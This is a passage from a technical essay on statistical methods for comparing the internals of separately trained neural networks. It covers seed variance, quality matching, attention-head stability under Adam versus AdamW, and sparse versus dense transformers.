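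Some of that narrow range was luck. Two runs gave the same label on 93.1% of the 9,815 questions, so at most 6.9% of the questions could be right in one run and wrong in the other. Half of that, 0.0345, is an upper limit on the average variance per question. By Jordan's reasoning about coin tosses, luck therefore contributes a standard deviation of at most $\sqrt{0.0345/9815}$, or 0.19 points. A range of 1.2 points over 100 runs suggests a total standard deviation of about 0.24 points, so luck could account for up to three fifths of the variance. By the standard test, these networks are about as close to equally good as any get.

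McCoy and colleagues then tested the 100 networks on HANS, a set of sentence pairs built to expose shortcuts. One shortcut is to assume that a sentence follows from another whenever it uses the same words. This works on most of MNLI but fails when the subject and object are swapped, since "the judge thanked the baker" does not imply "the baker thanked the judge". On these swaps, the networks' accuracy ranged from 0% to 66%, compared with 50% for guessing. Luck with the questions cannot explain that range, because it would add a standard deviation of at most 5 percentage points even with only 100 questions.

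The networks were reasonably consistent on five of HANS's six main categories. On the sixth, which contains the swaps, their accuracy ranged from 5% to 55%.

The difference in behaviour corresponds to a difference in the weights. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes a result by Juneja and colleagues, who grouped the same 100 networks by whether a low-loss path connects their weights. This produced two groups, essentially the networks that use syntax and those that rely on shared words. An interpretability researcher who examined one network from each group would probably find a real difference in mechanism and could easily attribute it to some other difference between the networks, such as the optimizer used to train them.

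Machine-learning researchers call a training recipe underspecified when it can produce networks that score about the same on the standard test but behave differently elsewhere. Here, syntax and the shortcut fit the training data almost equally well, so the random seed determines which one a network relies on. All 100 networks started from the same pretrained weights, so the experiment doesn't measure any variation that separate pretraining would add. BERT is an old model, and the size of the effect may be different in current ones. The effect still occurs, though. The three 3-billion-parameter baseline runs described earlier differed by up to 8 points on one kind of grammatical question.

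### Equal loss, different predictions

For language models, we can compare predictions token by token. Two models can have the same loss because each is better in different places. Suppose that in one context model $p$ gives the right token a probability of 0.8 and model $q$ gives it 0.4, and that in another context the numbers are reversed. Both have an average loss of 0.57 nats. With only two possible tokens, the Kullback–Leibler divergence

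$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_s p(s)\ln\frac{p(s)}{q(s)}$$

averages 0.36 nats over the two contexts.

Real models behave somewhat like this. If a token averages four bytes, the figures from Kishino and colleagues imply a divergence of about 0.3 nats per token between 410-million-parameter Pythia runs. In the steadier training recipes, losses vary between runs by only a few thousandths of a nat. The models agree moderately on individual benchmark questions, with a kappa of about 0.5, which is consistent with this pattern.

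Fehlauer and colleagues followed this divergence through training, using five seeds at each of the five PolyPythias sizes and 4,662 tokens of held-out text. The uniform phase described earlier lasts until about step 16. The models then converge until step 256, because they all learn to predict tokens by how common they are. They move apart until about step 2,000 as they begin to use context, each in its own way. After that they slowly converge again. Larger models do so faster, while the smallest finish about as far apart as they began.

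The loss fell throughout, so between steps 256 and 2,000 the models became better but less alike. By contrast, among the finished models described earlier, better networks were more similar. Whether better models are more or less alike can therefore depend on the stage of training, which is another reason to estimate the slope between quality and similarity from checkpoints close to those a study compares.

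The last phase starts as the models get better at using distant context, an ability other researchers have linked to induction circuits. Fehlauer and colleagues suggest that these circuits may stabilize training, but their only evidence is the timing. Their five seeds include seed 3, one of the two failed runs at 410 million parameters, which is in four of the ten possible pairs at that size. If the failure made its predictions less like those of the other runs, healthy runs of the largest model end up closer together than the published curve suggests.

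Runs look much more similar by a different measure. In *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training*, Chang, Tu and Bergen trained five 124-million-parameter GPT-2 models, each with its own initial weights and data order. They computed each model's surprisal for a million tokens in context. After step 1,000, the correlation between any two runs' surprisals stayed above 0.95.

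The two results are compatible. Some tokens are easy for every model and others are hard for every model, and this shared difficulty dominates the correlation. If surprise has a standard deviation of 3 nats over tokens (an assumed value), a correlation of 0.95 still leaves a typical difference between two runs of

$$3\sqrt{2 \times 0.05} \approx 0.95 \text{ nats}$$

on a single token. The Kishino figures imply about 0.8 if the differences on neighbouring tokens are independent. Fehlauer and colleagues point out a more extreme case, in which two models that predict only from word frequency, one far more confidently than the other, would correlate almost perfectly. A high correlation is therefore weak evidence that two runs make the same predictions.

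### Equal pretraining loss, unequal usefulness

Networks with the same pretraining loss can also differ in how useful they are for other tasks. Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022) studied this in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, using artificial text generated from models with known probabilities so that they could calculate the lowest achievable loss. Every network that reaches this minimum predicts the correct probabilities, so all such networks are equally good as measured by loss.

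"Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream" reports three ways to get different downstream accuracy at almost the same pretraining loss. Accuracy kept rising when pretraining continued after the loss had converged. Larger models did better than smaller ones. Ordinary training also beat a version with an added objective designed to spoil downstream performance without raising the loss.

These differences also appeared with linear probes, simple classifiers that read the answer from a fixed network's internal vectors. Many interpretability studies use probe accuracy as a structural measure. A study that compared probes in two networks of equal loss could therefore find a real difference caused only by extra training time, as in the chess model described earlier.

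Liu and colleagues explain the pattern by flatness. Near a minimum, adding small independent random changes with variance $\eta^2$ to every weight raises the loss by about

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\eta^2\,\mathrm{tr}(H)$$

on average, where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss and $\mathrm{tr}(H)$ the sum of its diagonal. A small trace means a flat minimum. Text stays partly unpredictable even for a perfect model, so each batch keeps pushing the weights in a slightly different direction after the loss has converged. Liu and colleagues prove that this noise moves the weights towards flatter minima, and they found a strong correlation between flatness and downstream accuracy among networks with equal loss.

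The correlation does not prove that flatness is the cause, since training time and model size changed along with flatness. Networks that compute the same function can also differ in flatness. In a network with ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise, doubling the weights into a unit and halving the weights out of it changes the trace but leaves every prediction the same. Flatter minima are not necessarily easier to interpret, either. SAM is designed to find flat minima, but the two SAM-trained classifiers in the table had inverted maps.

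The finding that loss does not determine usefulness is better supported than the explanation, but it also has limits. Nobody can train a network to the lowest possible loss on real text, so the experiments describe an extreme case. In the plots of accuracy over training time, the error bars for one dataset come from five seeds of the probe, not from repeated pretraining, and the more realistic dataset has no error bars. Some of the differences between separately trained networks could be chance variation between runs.

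### Which quality measure should match

Parity on held-out loss is still the natural place to start, because loss is cheap to measure, precise, and sensitive to almost everything a language model learns. Its weakness is that it averages over all text. Suppose that a circuit matters for 1% of tokens, and that one recipe is worse by 0.5 nats on exactly those. The average loss changes by

$$0.01 \times 0.5 = 0.005 \text{ nats}$$

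which is well inside the margin of 0.011 nats calculated for the invented example. Two recipes could pass the equivalence test and still differ widely in the ability that the study examines.

The remedy suggested earlier for induction circuits, which is to test the relevant ability as well, also applies to other mechanisms. A study of syntax could use subject–object swaps. But showing parity on such a test can be expensive. If a range of 66 points over 100 runs corresponds to a standard deviation of about 13, the formula for equivalence tests asks for

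$$17 \times \left(\frac{13}{5}\right)^2 \approx 115$$

runs per recipe to show parity within 5 points on the swaps. For the standard MNLI score, three runs per recipe would be plenty for parity within a single point. The measures most relevant to a mechanism can thus be the ones on which parity is hardest to establish.

Like loss, a targeted ability is a post-treatment variable, so matching on it can remove the effect under study. Two networks chosen to be equally good at repeating text will tend to have equally strong induction circuits, whatever effect the optimizer has on those circuits. Matching on ability makes sense only for a narrower claim, such as that two networks reach the same ability by different mechanisms.

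A reasonable compromise is to require that networks match on overall loss, and to report each run's targeted score beside its structural measure. Readers can then see whether the two are correlated among runs of the same recipe. This reporting would have immediately revealed the two groups of BERT networks, which the MNLI scores did not show.

### A structural measure has its own spread

A structural measure also has a between-run standard deviation of its own, and matching on quality may hardly reduce it. For runs of one recipe, split the measure into a part that follows the loss and a remainder $u$ that does not:

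$$\mathrm{Var}(S) = b^2\,\mathrm{Var}(L) + \mathrm{Var}(u)$$

Suppose the interpretability score has a standard deviation of 0.03 between runs. If the score changes by 0.5 per nat of loss and the loss has a standard deviation of 0.0025 nats, differences in loss contribute about 0.2% of the variance in the score. With a steeper slope of 0.9 and a noisy training recipe whose loss varies by 0.01 nats, they contribute 9%. In either case, runs with equal losses would have nearly the same spread in their scores as runs chosen at random.

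Now let the team train three networks with each optimizer, all with the same loss.

| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard optimizer | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.03 |
| New optimizer | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.03 |

The difference in means is still 0.05, and quality explains none of it. The standard error of the difference is $0.03\sqrt{2/3}$, or 0.0245, so $t$ is 2.04, below the 2.78 needed for significance with six runs. The team cannot yet claim that the optimizer matters. If the true difference is 0.05 and the true spread is 0.03, the team would need seven runs of each recipe for an 80% chance of a significant result. If the spread had been 0.01, three runs of each recipe would have given a $t$ of 6.1.

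A study can therefore train far fewer networks if it chooses a measure that varies less between runs. The number of neurons of a given type in each layer usually varies less than the properties of one neuron, and whether previous-token heads exist varies less than the layer in which they form. Some measures, such as the share of universal neurons, compare networks with one another. Five runs form ten pairs, but each run belongs to four of them, so the pairs are not independent and a study should resample the runs rather than the pairs.

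For some measures, a standard deviation is the wrong summary. If a recipe produces aligned maps in 80% of runs and inverted maps in the other 20%, two single runs of it will have opposite maps

$$2 \times 0.8 \times 0.2 = 32\%$$

of the time. Three runs will all be aligned about half the time and give no sign that inversion is possible. The quantity to compare between recipes is then the share of aligned runs, and distinguishing a share of 80% from one of 50% takes about 40 runs of each recipe, however closely their losses match.

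## An optimizer experiment: attention heads under Adam and AdamW

One published study closely resembles the invented example. In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) trained 1,210 small language models to test whether the same attention heads form with every seed. They report that heads are more repeatable with AdamW than with Adam, and that switching to AdamW doesn't reduce performance. If they are right about performance, a difference in quality can't explain why the heads are more repeatable.

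### What changed between the recipes

Adam moves each weight according to a running average of its recent gradients, divided by their typical size. AdamW does the same and also shrinks every weight slightly at each step, which is called weight decay. Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, write the two parts of a step as

$$\theta_t' = \theta_t - \gamma\,\frac{\hat m_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t}+\epsilon}, \qquad \theta_{t+1} = \theta_t' - \gamma\lambda\,\theta_t$$

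where $\theta$ stands for the weights, $\gamma$ for the learning rate, $\hat m$ and $\hat v$ for the running averages of the gradient and its square, and $\lambda$ for the strength of the decay. With $\lambda = 0$, AdamW is simply Adam. Bali and colleagues used $\lambda = 0.1$ for AdamW and no decay for Adam, so their experiment mainly tests weight decay. The lay summary of *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* on the website of ICML, a machine-learning conference, also credits weight decay for the steadier heads.

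The smaller models had 2, 4 or 8 layers and 8 or 16 heads per layer, with or without MLP layers. Each of these 12 architectures was trained with both optimizers. The other two configurations are GPT-2-small trained with each optimizer.

| Models | Configurations | Runs of each | Training text | Learning rate with Adam | Learning rate with AdamW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 4 or 8 layers | 24 | 50 | 2 billion tokens of C4 (web text) | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
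| GPT-2-small, 12 layers | 2 | 5 | 9 billion tokens of OpenWebText | 0.00005 | 0.0001 |

The published settings for GPT-2-small differ in learning rate as well as weight decay, so comparing them can't show which change made the model's heads steadier. The evidence that weight decay has this effect comes from the smaller models.

### How the stability score works

The numbering of heads is arbitrary, so the score has to find each head's counterpart in the other runs. Bali and colleagues choose one run as the anchor and compute the score in four steps:

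1. Give the anchor and another run the same prompt. For one head from each, write out all the attention weights as a list and compute the cosine similarity of the two lists, which is 1 if they are proportional and 0 if they do not overlap.
2. Average this similarity over 100 prompts.
3. Repeat for every head in the same layer of the other run, and keep the highest average.
4. Average these best matches over all the other runs.

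For head $i$ of anchor run $m$, with $N$ runs in total, the stability is

$$S_i = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{n \neq m}\,\max_j\, \bar s_{ij}^{(m,n)}$$

where $\bar s_{ij}^{(m,n)}$ is the average similarity from step 2. The score of a layer is the average over its heads.

In a prompt of two tokens, the first token can attend only to itself. In one head, the second token gives 0.9 of its attention to the first token and 0.1 to itself, and in the other head it gives 0.7 and 0.3. Listed row by row, the two heads' attention weights are (1, 0, 0.9, 0.1) and (1, 0, 0.7, 0.3), and their cosine similarity is 0.98. If the second token attended only to the first token in one head and only to itself in the other, the similarity would still be 0.5, because the first token's row is the same in every head.

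Suppose a layer has two heads, labeled A and B in the anchor run, C and D in a second run, and E and F in a third. The numbers are averages over prompts.

| | C | D | E | F | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.50 | (0.95 + 0.85)/2 = 0.90 |
| B | 0.55 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.70 | (0.80 + 0.70)/2 = 0.75 |

The layer scores 0.825. A and B both have D as their best match in the second run, which the method allows. If each head could be matched only once, the best overall pairing would match B with C, and B's stability would fall to 0.625. A high score therefore doesn't guarantee that every head has its own counterpart.

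### A dip in the middle layers

In an 8-layer model with 8 heads per layer, trained with Adam, stability was about 1.0 in layer 1 and about 0.70 in layer 5. In nearly all the deeper models, the least stable layer was around the middle. The gap between the most and least stable layers widened with model depth. It was also somewhat larger with 8 heads per layer than with 16, which may be partly because a good match is easier to find among more candidates.

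AdamW clearly raised stability in every attention-only model and in the 8- and 12-layer models with MLPs. The gains were small in the 2- and 4-layer models with MLPs.

Bali and colleagues also compared each head with the others in its layer and found that heads were much more alike in early and late layers than in middle ones. If all the heads in a layer have similar attention patterns, any one matches any other well, so part of the dip may reflect how varied a layer's heads are rather than how repeatable they are. The universal-neuron studies handled this problem by subtracting a chance level. Here, the average similarity between different heads of one network, which Bali and colleagues have already computed, could serve as a rough baseline.

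The residual stream appeared more stable than the heads, and the optimizer made little difference to it. But Bali and colleagues measured the residual stream with CKA and the heads with best-match cosine similarity, so a 0.9 for one is not comparable to a 0.7 for the other. CKA's chance level could also be high here, because it grows with the ratio of dimensions to inputs. If each of the 100 prompts contributed one vector, there would be only 100 inputs for 512 or 768 dimensions.

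### The parity claim

Bali and colleagues measured perplexity on WikiText-2, a set of Wikipedia articles. They write that switching to AdamW typically leaves perplexity "nearly unchanged", and in a caption they report "no significant difference in performance". They plot the perplexities but give no equivalence margin or equivalence test.

Small gaps are easy to miss in a plot. At a perplexity of 30 (an assumed value), a difference of 0.02 nats is 0.6 points, or 2% of the height of a bar that starts at zero. Other experiments suggest that gaps of about this size are realistic:

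- *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity* (2026) trained models on Wikipedia text with AdamW. Raising the weight decay from 0.00001 to 0.1 lowered validation loss from 3.505 to 3.484, or by 0.020 nats.
- Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, trained 60-million-parameter models. Raising the decay from 0 to 0.1 increased validation loss from 3.72 to 3.73.

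The direction of weight decay's effect differs between these experiments, so a reader can't assume that it leaves quality unchanged or predict which recipe it favours. The learning rate is also a concern for the GPT-2-small pair. In *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity*, raising AdamW's learning rate from 0.0005 to 0.001 lowered the loss by 0.044 nats, twice the effect of weight decay.

The number of runs also limits how closely two recipes can be shown to match. If the spread between runs is 0.011 nats, as in Kirouane's Greek models, and the observed averages are identical, fifty runs per recipe could show parity to within about 0.004 nats, and five runs only to within about 0.013. The spread here could easily be larger, because each update used only five sequences, or about 5,000 tokens if they had the full length of 1,024.

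WikiText-2 is also a different kind of text from the training data. Jordan's image classifiers were nearly equal on ordinary pictures but differed on unfamiliar ones, so models that match on Wikipedia could still differ on web text, or the other way round. Held-out text from C4 and OpenWebText would give a more direct check. Because Bali and colleagues released the weights of all their runs, anyone could compute these losses and the equivalence intervals without training any models.

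A loss gap of 0.02 nats seems unlikely to explain much of the increase in head stability under AdamW, at least in the smaller models. Suppose that AdamW raised a middle layer's stability from 0.70 to 0.80. For the loss gap to explain the whole gain, stability would have to rise by 5 for each nat that the loss fell, which is several times the slope estimated earlier for interpretability scores. Stability can't exceed 1, so a slope that steep could hold only over a small fraction of a nat.

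### Untrained networks may score 0.8

It isn't even clear that better models should have steadier heads. Suppose that a head computes a raw score $z$ for each earlier token and gives that token attention in proportion to $e^z$. If the scores are normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$ and are unrelated between two heads, then on long prompts the cosine similarity of their attention is about

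$$\frac{(\mathrm{E}\,e^{z})^2}{\mathrm{E}\,e^{2z}} = \frac{e^{\sigma^2}}{e^{2\sigma^2}} = e^{-\sigma^2}$$

In the 8-layer models, the published initial settings imply that $\sigma$ is about 0.64 before training, for which the formula gives a similarity of 0.66. On prompts of 15 to 80 tokens, the length Bali and colleagues used, the similarity should be nearer 0.8, because the early tokens have few others to attend to. Picking the best match raises it a little more.

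By this estimate, the middle layers of an untrained network would have a higher stability score than the 0.70 that Bali and colleagues found after training. Heads probably become less alike as they specialize, at least for part of training, so a worse model could have the higher score. The slope would then have the opposite sign from what a reader might assume. The training settings save a copy of each network every 66,285 steps, so the team could measure the slope from its own checkpoints.

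Stability fell sharply when Bali and colleagues lengthened the prompts from 5 to 50 tokens. They attribute the drop to greater variability in how tokens interact, but the same arithmetic must explain part of it, because the rows that are alike in every head make up a smaller share of a long prompt.

### Why weight decay might raise the score

Even if the two recipes are equally good, the higher score has several possible causes.

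Weight decay flattens attention by shrinking the query and key weights, whose product determines the raw scores. If both shrink by 10%, the raw scores shrink by 19%. With $\sigma = 1$, the similarity of two unrelated heads would then rise from 0.37 to 0.52, even though the tokens each head scores highest would be no more repeatable across runs.

Bali and colleagues favour an explanation based on weight norms, which measure the overall size of the weights. They found that heads were less stable in layers with larger query weights, and that AdamW reduced the size of the heads' outputs. Eight of their 26 correlations between query norm and stability come from 2-layer models, where the correlation is always 1 or −1 because there are only two points. The other 18 are all negative, ranging from −0.03 to −0.96. This is suggestive, but the correlations are across layers, so anything else that peaks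 in the middle of the network would produce the same pattern.

Query norm is also ambiguous, because doubling a head's query weights and halving its key weights changes the norm but leaves every attention weight the same. *Multi-Head Self Attention is a Parameter Identification Mechanism* (2026) studied weight changes that leave attention unaffected. It found that a measure of the query and key weights that stays constant under plain gradient descent changed under AdamW. A norm computed from the product of the query and key matrices would avoid this ambiguity.

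**Attention sinks.** Many heads give a large share of their attention to the first token, whatever it is. Gu and colleagues call a head a sink if this share exceeds 30% on average. Suppose that every token in two heads gives a share $w$ to the first token and the rest to one other token, never the same one in both heads. On a long prompt, their similarity is about

$$\frac{w^2}{w^2 + (1-w)^2}$$

which is 0.50 for $w = 0.5$ and 0.94 for $w = 0.8$. Two heads with strong sinks therefore look almost identical even if they otherwise attend to completely different tokens.

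| Weight decay | Heads with a sink (%) | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15.2 | 3.72 |
| 0.1 | 18.2 | 3.73 |
| 0.5 | 41.1 | 3.80 |
| 1.0 | 37.7 | 3.90 |
| 2.0 | 6.1 | 4.23 |

In Gu and colleagues' results, a weight decay of 0.1 adds only 3 percentage points. But Bali and colleagues trained for many more steps, so the same weight decay had more time to take effect. Gu and colleagues also found weaker sinks at smaller learning rates, even with extra training steps to compensate. The Adam runs in the GPT-2-small pair had the smaller learning rate, so sinks could account for part of the difference between the two sets of runs.

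Heads with attention sinks may also contribute little to the model's output. *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs* found that more than 12% of heads were inactive on average, and that removing them in specific contexts kept MMLU accuracy within 1% of the original. Bali and colleagues removed heads one at a time and found that, in later layers, removing unstable heads tended to affect perplexity more. The correlations were small and noisy, but they are consistent with some of the most repeatable heads being repeatable because they do very little.

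**Forgetting the initial weights.** *How to set AdamW's weight decay as you scale model and dataset size* shows that AdamW's weights are a moving average of recent updates. The average reaches back about $1/(\gamma\lambda)$ steps, which is 100,000 for Bali and colleagues' AdamW runs. With full-length sequences, the smaller models trained for about 390,000 steps, so the share of the initial weights still present at the end is

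$$(1 - \gamma\lambda)^{390{,}000} \approx e^{-3.9} \approx 0.02$$

With Adam, the final weights still include the initial weights in full. The initial weights differ from seed to seed, so removing them could make runs more alike. In Gu and colleagues' setup, a weight decay of 0.1 leaves roughly two thirds of the initial weights, so the effect of weight decay on internals may depend heavily on how long the model is trained.

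This explanation resembles an older result from Madhyastha and Jain. They found that attention in their small text classifiers varied greatly between seeds on some datasets, and that averaging the weights over training made it significantly steadier. Averaging weights is different from averaging updates, so the resemblance is only suggestive.

The released weights would allow simple tests of these explanations. To test for flatter attention, a researcher could scale down the raw scores in the Adam models until their attention is as spread out as in the AdamW models, and recompute stability. To test for sinks, they could drop the first token's column and rescale the rest of each row. Any gain that remained after both changes would be better evidence that weight decay makes heads learn the same things. Even then, the score would measure only which tokens a head attends to, and two heads can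 attend to the same tokens but write different information into the residual stream.

### One anchor for fifty runs

Each configuration's score depends on a single anchor run, as in the count of universal neurons by Gurnee and colleagues. To see how much uncertainty this adds, write the best-match similarity of runs $m$ and $n$ as

$$s_{mn} = \mu + a_m + a_n + e_{mn}$$

where $a_m$ describes how typical run $m$ is and has standard deviation $\sigma_a$. With one anchor, $a_m$ appears in every comparison and never averages out. Leaving out the noise $e_{mn}$, the standard error of the score with one anchor, and with each run as the anchor in turn, is:

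| Runs | One anchor | Every run as anchor |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | $1.12\,\sigma_a$ | $0.89\,\sigma_a$ |
| 50 | $1.01\,\sigma_a$ | $0.28\,\sigma_a$ |

With one anchor, training 50 runs instead of 5 hardly improves the estimate. If $\sigma_a$ were 0.02, the difference between two optimizers would have a standard error of about 0.03 no matter how many runs the team trained. The paper also does not report whether any anchor was a failed run.

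Luck with anchors is still an unlikely explanation for the main result. Bali and colleagues describe clear gains from AdamW in nine of the study's 13 matched pairs of configurations and small gains in the other four. If AdamW were equally likely to help or hurt in each pair, all 13 would show gains in about one in 8,000 studies. The size of the gain in any one architecture is much less certain than its direction.

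### Other evidence on weight decay

No independent replication of the stability result seems to have appeared yet. A study with a related design, *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025), uses 154 checkpoints of nine Pythia-14M seeds to check whether heads that help resolve ambiguous words arise at similar times and places. All nine runs use the same training recipe, so the study can't test the effect of the optimizer.

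There is better evidence that weight decay changes other internal properties. *Weight decay induces low-rank attention layers* (2024) found that stronger decay sharply reduced the rank of the product of the query and key matrices in 125-million-parameter models. Rank is the number of independent directions a matrix uses. Han and colleagues saw the same trend in a 1-billion-parameter model, where a decay of 1.0 roughly halved the rank, but the matrices were still close to full rank at the default decay of 0.1.

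Han and colleagues varied the decay over several values rather than comparing only two recipes. This can partly make up for having few seeds, because five networks would fall into exactly the predicted order by chance only one time in 120.

They also found that simple probes for sentiment and topic tended to be more accurate in models trained with more weight decay. For a 1-billion-parameter model trained on 140 tokens per parameter, the loss rose from 2.609 nats with a decay of 0.1 to 2.621 with 0.3 and 2.706 with 1.0. If lower loss normally makes probes more accurate, model quality can't explain the improvement in that model and may have hidden part of it. With 20 tokens per parameter, a decay above 0.1 lowered the loss, so quality could have contributed to the improvement.

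In a much smaller experiment, *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) separates the effects of an optimizer's parts more cleanly. It trained networks to add numbers modulo 31, using a version of Adam that adds weight decay to the gradient before rescaling it. Changing the balance between gradient and decay for each neuron changed which circuit formed. Multiplying both by the same factor, which preserves their balance, brought back the usual circuit in five seeds. The networks are far simpler than language models, but this kind of control could show which part of a training recipe causes a structural difference.

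### Muon and unequal quality

Equal model quality is much harder to achieve with Muon, an optimizer that has become popular for language models. Muon approximately orthogonalizes the update to each weight matrix, so that the update is about equally strong in all its directions. *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026) trained two language models and two vision transformers with Muon and AdamW from matched initial weights. With equal data, Muon had the lower test loss in all 20 paired comparisons. With equal training time, however, AdamW did better on language because Muon's steps take longer.

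The gap in loss can be large. In *IMU-1* (2026), switching from AdamW to a Muon variant called NorMuon lowered training loss from 3.250 to 3.156 with the same number of tokens. Depending on which of the earlier slopes is used, that 0.094-nat gap would account for nearly all of the difference in the invented example or more than all of it. A study of Muon's effect on internals therefore needs to match or adjust for loss, though a study of moderate weight decay may not need to.

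Several papers already report internal differences. *Muon in Vision Transformers* (2026) compared the two optimizers under the same training recipe and found the largest difference in the gradients of the query, key and value matrices, which were spread over many more directions with Muon. Huang (2026) studied simple linear networks in *Muon as a Residual Connection* and found that Muon can learn representations that fit their immediate target more slowly but are easier for later layers to use. *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam* (2026) makes a broader claim in its title. If such a comparison fixes only the data, the better features could result from the lower loss.

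## Experiments on sparse architectures: four ways to handle unequal quality

Unlike Muon, which tends to lower the loss, architectures built for interpretability usually raise it, because most of them rely on sparsity. A sparse network can use only a few of its neurons, weights or attention links at a time, in the hope that each will then have one clear function. For the same training compute, it usually predicts text worse than an ordinary, or dense, network. Researchers who compare the internals of the two therefore have to match their quality or state what matching it would require.

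An early design seemed to avoid the problem of unequal quality. Anthropic's *Softmax Linear Units* (2022) introduced a new activation function, the rule that turns a neuron's input into its output. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, 2026) reports that this function increased the share of neurons that respond to a single human-interpretable concept without sacrificing performance. The claim of equal performance needs the same support as the one for AdamW. The claim about interpretable neurons is also open to doubt. Korznikov and colleagues point out that lower neuron activity can hide neurons with several meanings instead of eliminating them, a caveat they credit to the Anthropic researchers.

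### Matching the loss with a narrower dense network

In the sparse models that Korznikov and colleagues trained on children's stories, each MLP layer computes

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = V_{\text{out}}\,\mathrm{TopK}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(V_{\text{in}}\,x)\big)$$

where TopK keeps the $K$ largest activations and sets the rest to zero. Their main model has 8,192 neurons per layer and keeps 8 of them active for each token. It scored 0.866 on the yes-or-no test of interpretability described earlier, with a 95% interval from 0.82 to 0.91. They chose this model for its sparsity and its small number of dead neurons, so they did not pick it for its score.

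The dense baselines are the three networks in the earlier table. The loss-matched one scored 0.605, the width-matched one 0.667 and the narrowest 0.565. Korznikov and colleagues describe the gap between the loss-matched network's 0.605 and the sparse model's 0.866 as a 43% improvement, but that percentage depends on where the scale starts. The sparse model's score is three and a half times as high when both are measured from 0.5, the level expected from guessing. The plain difference of 0.261 is easier to interpret.

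The loss match is approximate because the dense models come only in successively doubled widths. Each doubling lowers the loss by about 0.04 nats according to the fitted formula, so the closest dense model could be up to 0.02 nats away. Even at the steep slope of 0.9 per nat, that gap accounts for less than 0.02 of the difference in score.

Width is a bigger problem. The loss-matched dense network has only an eighth as many neurons as the sparse one, so comparing them mixes the effects of sparsity and width. Matching width instead avoids this but reintroduces a difference in quality, because the wide dense network's loss is about 0.12 nats lower.

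Together the two baselines are more useful than either alone. Suppose that the effects simply add up. Let $w$ be the effect of having eight times as many neurons, $q$ the effect of the wide dense network's lower loss, and $\tau$ the effect of sparsity at equal loss and width. Then

$$w + \tau = 0.866 - 0.605 = 0.261, \qquad \tau - q = 0.866 - 0.667 = 0.199$$

and subtracting gives $w + q = 0.062$. If neither extra width nor better quality lowers the score, $\tau$ must lie between 0.199 and 0.261. The study can't show how the 0.062 divides between width and quality, but it hardly matters for the conclusion.

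Because all of these models share one seed, the published intervals leave out variation between runs. By the formula for two single runs, the smaller difference of 0.199 would not be significant if the between-run standard deviation exceeded $0.199/2.77$, or 0.072. The scores of the three dense networks have a standard deviation of 0.05, which includes the effects of a 32-fold range in width and of sampling neurons. Three networks are weak evidence about variation between runs, but chance seems unlikely to explain the result.

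Anyone could strengthen the evidence without further training by scoring more of the released models. Of the 35 models, 28 are sparse and 7 are dense, and the published scores cover only four. If the other sparse models also scored well above dense ones of similar loss, a quirk of one network could not explain the difference. Some doubt would remain because the models share a seed and data order.

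There are two more reasons to question what the score measures. With 8 of 8,192 neurons active, an average neuron fires on about 0.1% of tokens. In the test, a language model has to distinguish contexts where a neuron fires from those where it doesn't, which may be easier for a neuron that fires rarely. A high score also doesn't by itself show that training produced meaningful neurons, since the partly random autoencoders described earlier scored about as well on a similar test.

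Korznikov and colleagues repeated one part of their work with three seeds. They trained sparse autoencoders and transcoders, which predict an MLP layer's output from its input, to see which would recover the sparse model's own neurons. Average similarity to the true output vectors was 0.709 for transcoders and 0.464 for autoencoders, each with a standard deviation of 0.0001. The seed used to train the autoencoder or transcoder therefore had little effect on this result. But every run used the same layer of the same transformer, so the standard deviations don't measure how much the result would vary between transformers.

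### Comparing circuits that do a task equally well

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) made the weights sparse instead of the activations. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, they trained models on Python code and, after each update, set all but the largest entries of every weight matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero.

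They judged interpretability by the size of the circuit that a model needs for a simple task. Each of their 20 tasks offers two possible continuations, such as closing a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each model and task, they searched for the smallest sufficient circuit as follows:

1. Attach an on-off switch to every node, meaning every neuron, attention channel, and point where a component reads from or writes to the residual stream.
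2. Replace the activation of each switched-off node with its average over the pretraining text.
3. Train the switches to lower the task loss and the number of nodes kept at the same time.
4. Adjust the number of nodes until the task loss is 0.15 nats, then count the edges, which are the nonzero weights between the remaining nodes.

A task loss of 0.15 corresponds to a probability of about $e^{-0.15} = 0.86$ for the right answer. Holding this loss fixed matters because pruning can always produce a smaller circuit that does the task worse. Gao and colleagues also chose a sparse and a dense model with comparable pretraining loss, so the comparison holds both network quality and circuit quality equal. The sparse model's circuits were roughly 16 times smaller than the dense model's, and the ratio was about the same at every target loss they tried.

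This comparison uses one network of each kind. The 16-fold ratio in circuit size is a difference of $\ln 16 \approx 2.77$ in log circuit size. For that difference to be insignificant between two single runs, log circuit size would need a between-run standard deviation of at least 1. Circuits from two runs of one recipe would then routinely differ in size by a factor of three or more, even after averaging over 20 tasks. That much variation seems very unlikely, although no one appears to have measured it.

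Part of the ratio may come from how the method counts edges. If a circuit keeps 20 channels and 10 neurons that read from them, a dense network has 200 edges between them, because all its weights are nonzero. A sparse network has far fewer, because most of those weights are zero. Fewer connections make a circuit easier to follow, but a count of nodes would show whether the sparse network also uses fewer parts. The pruning method could also bias the comparison. Each reported circuit is only the smallest it found, so if it works less well on dense networks, their true minimum is smaller than reported.

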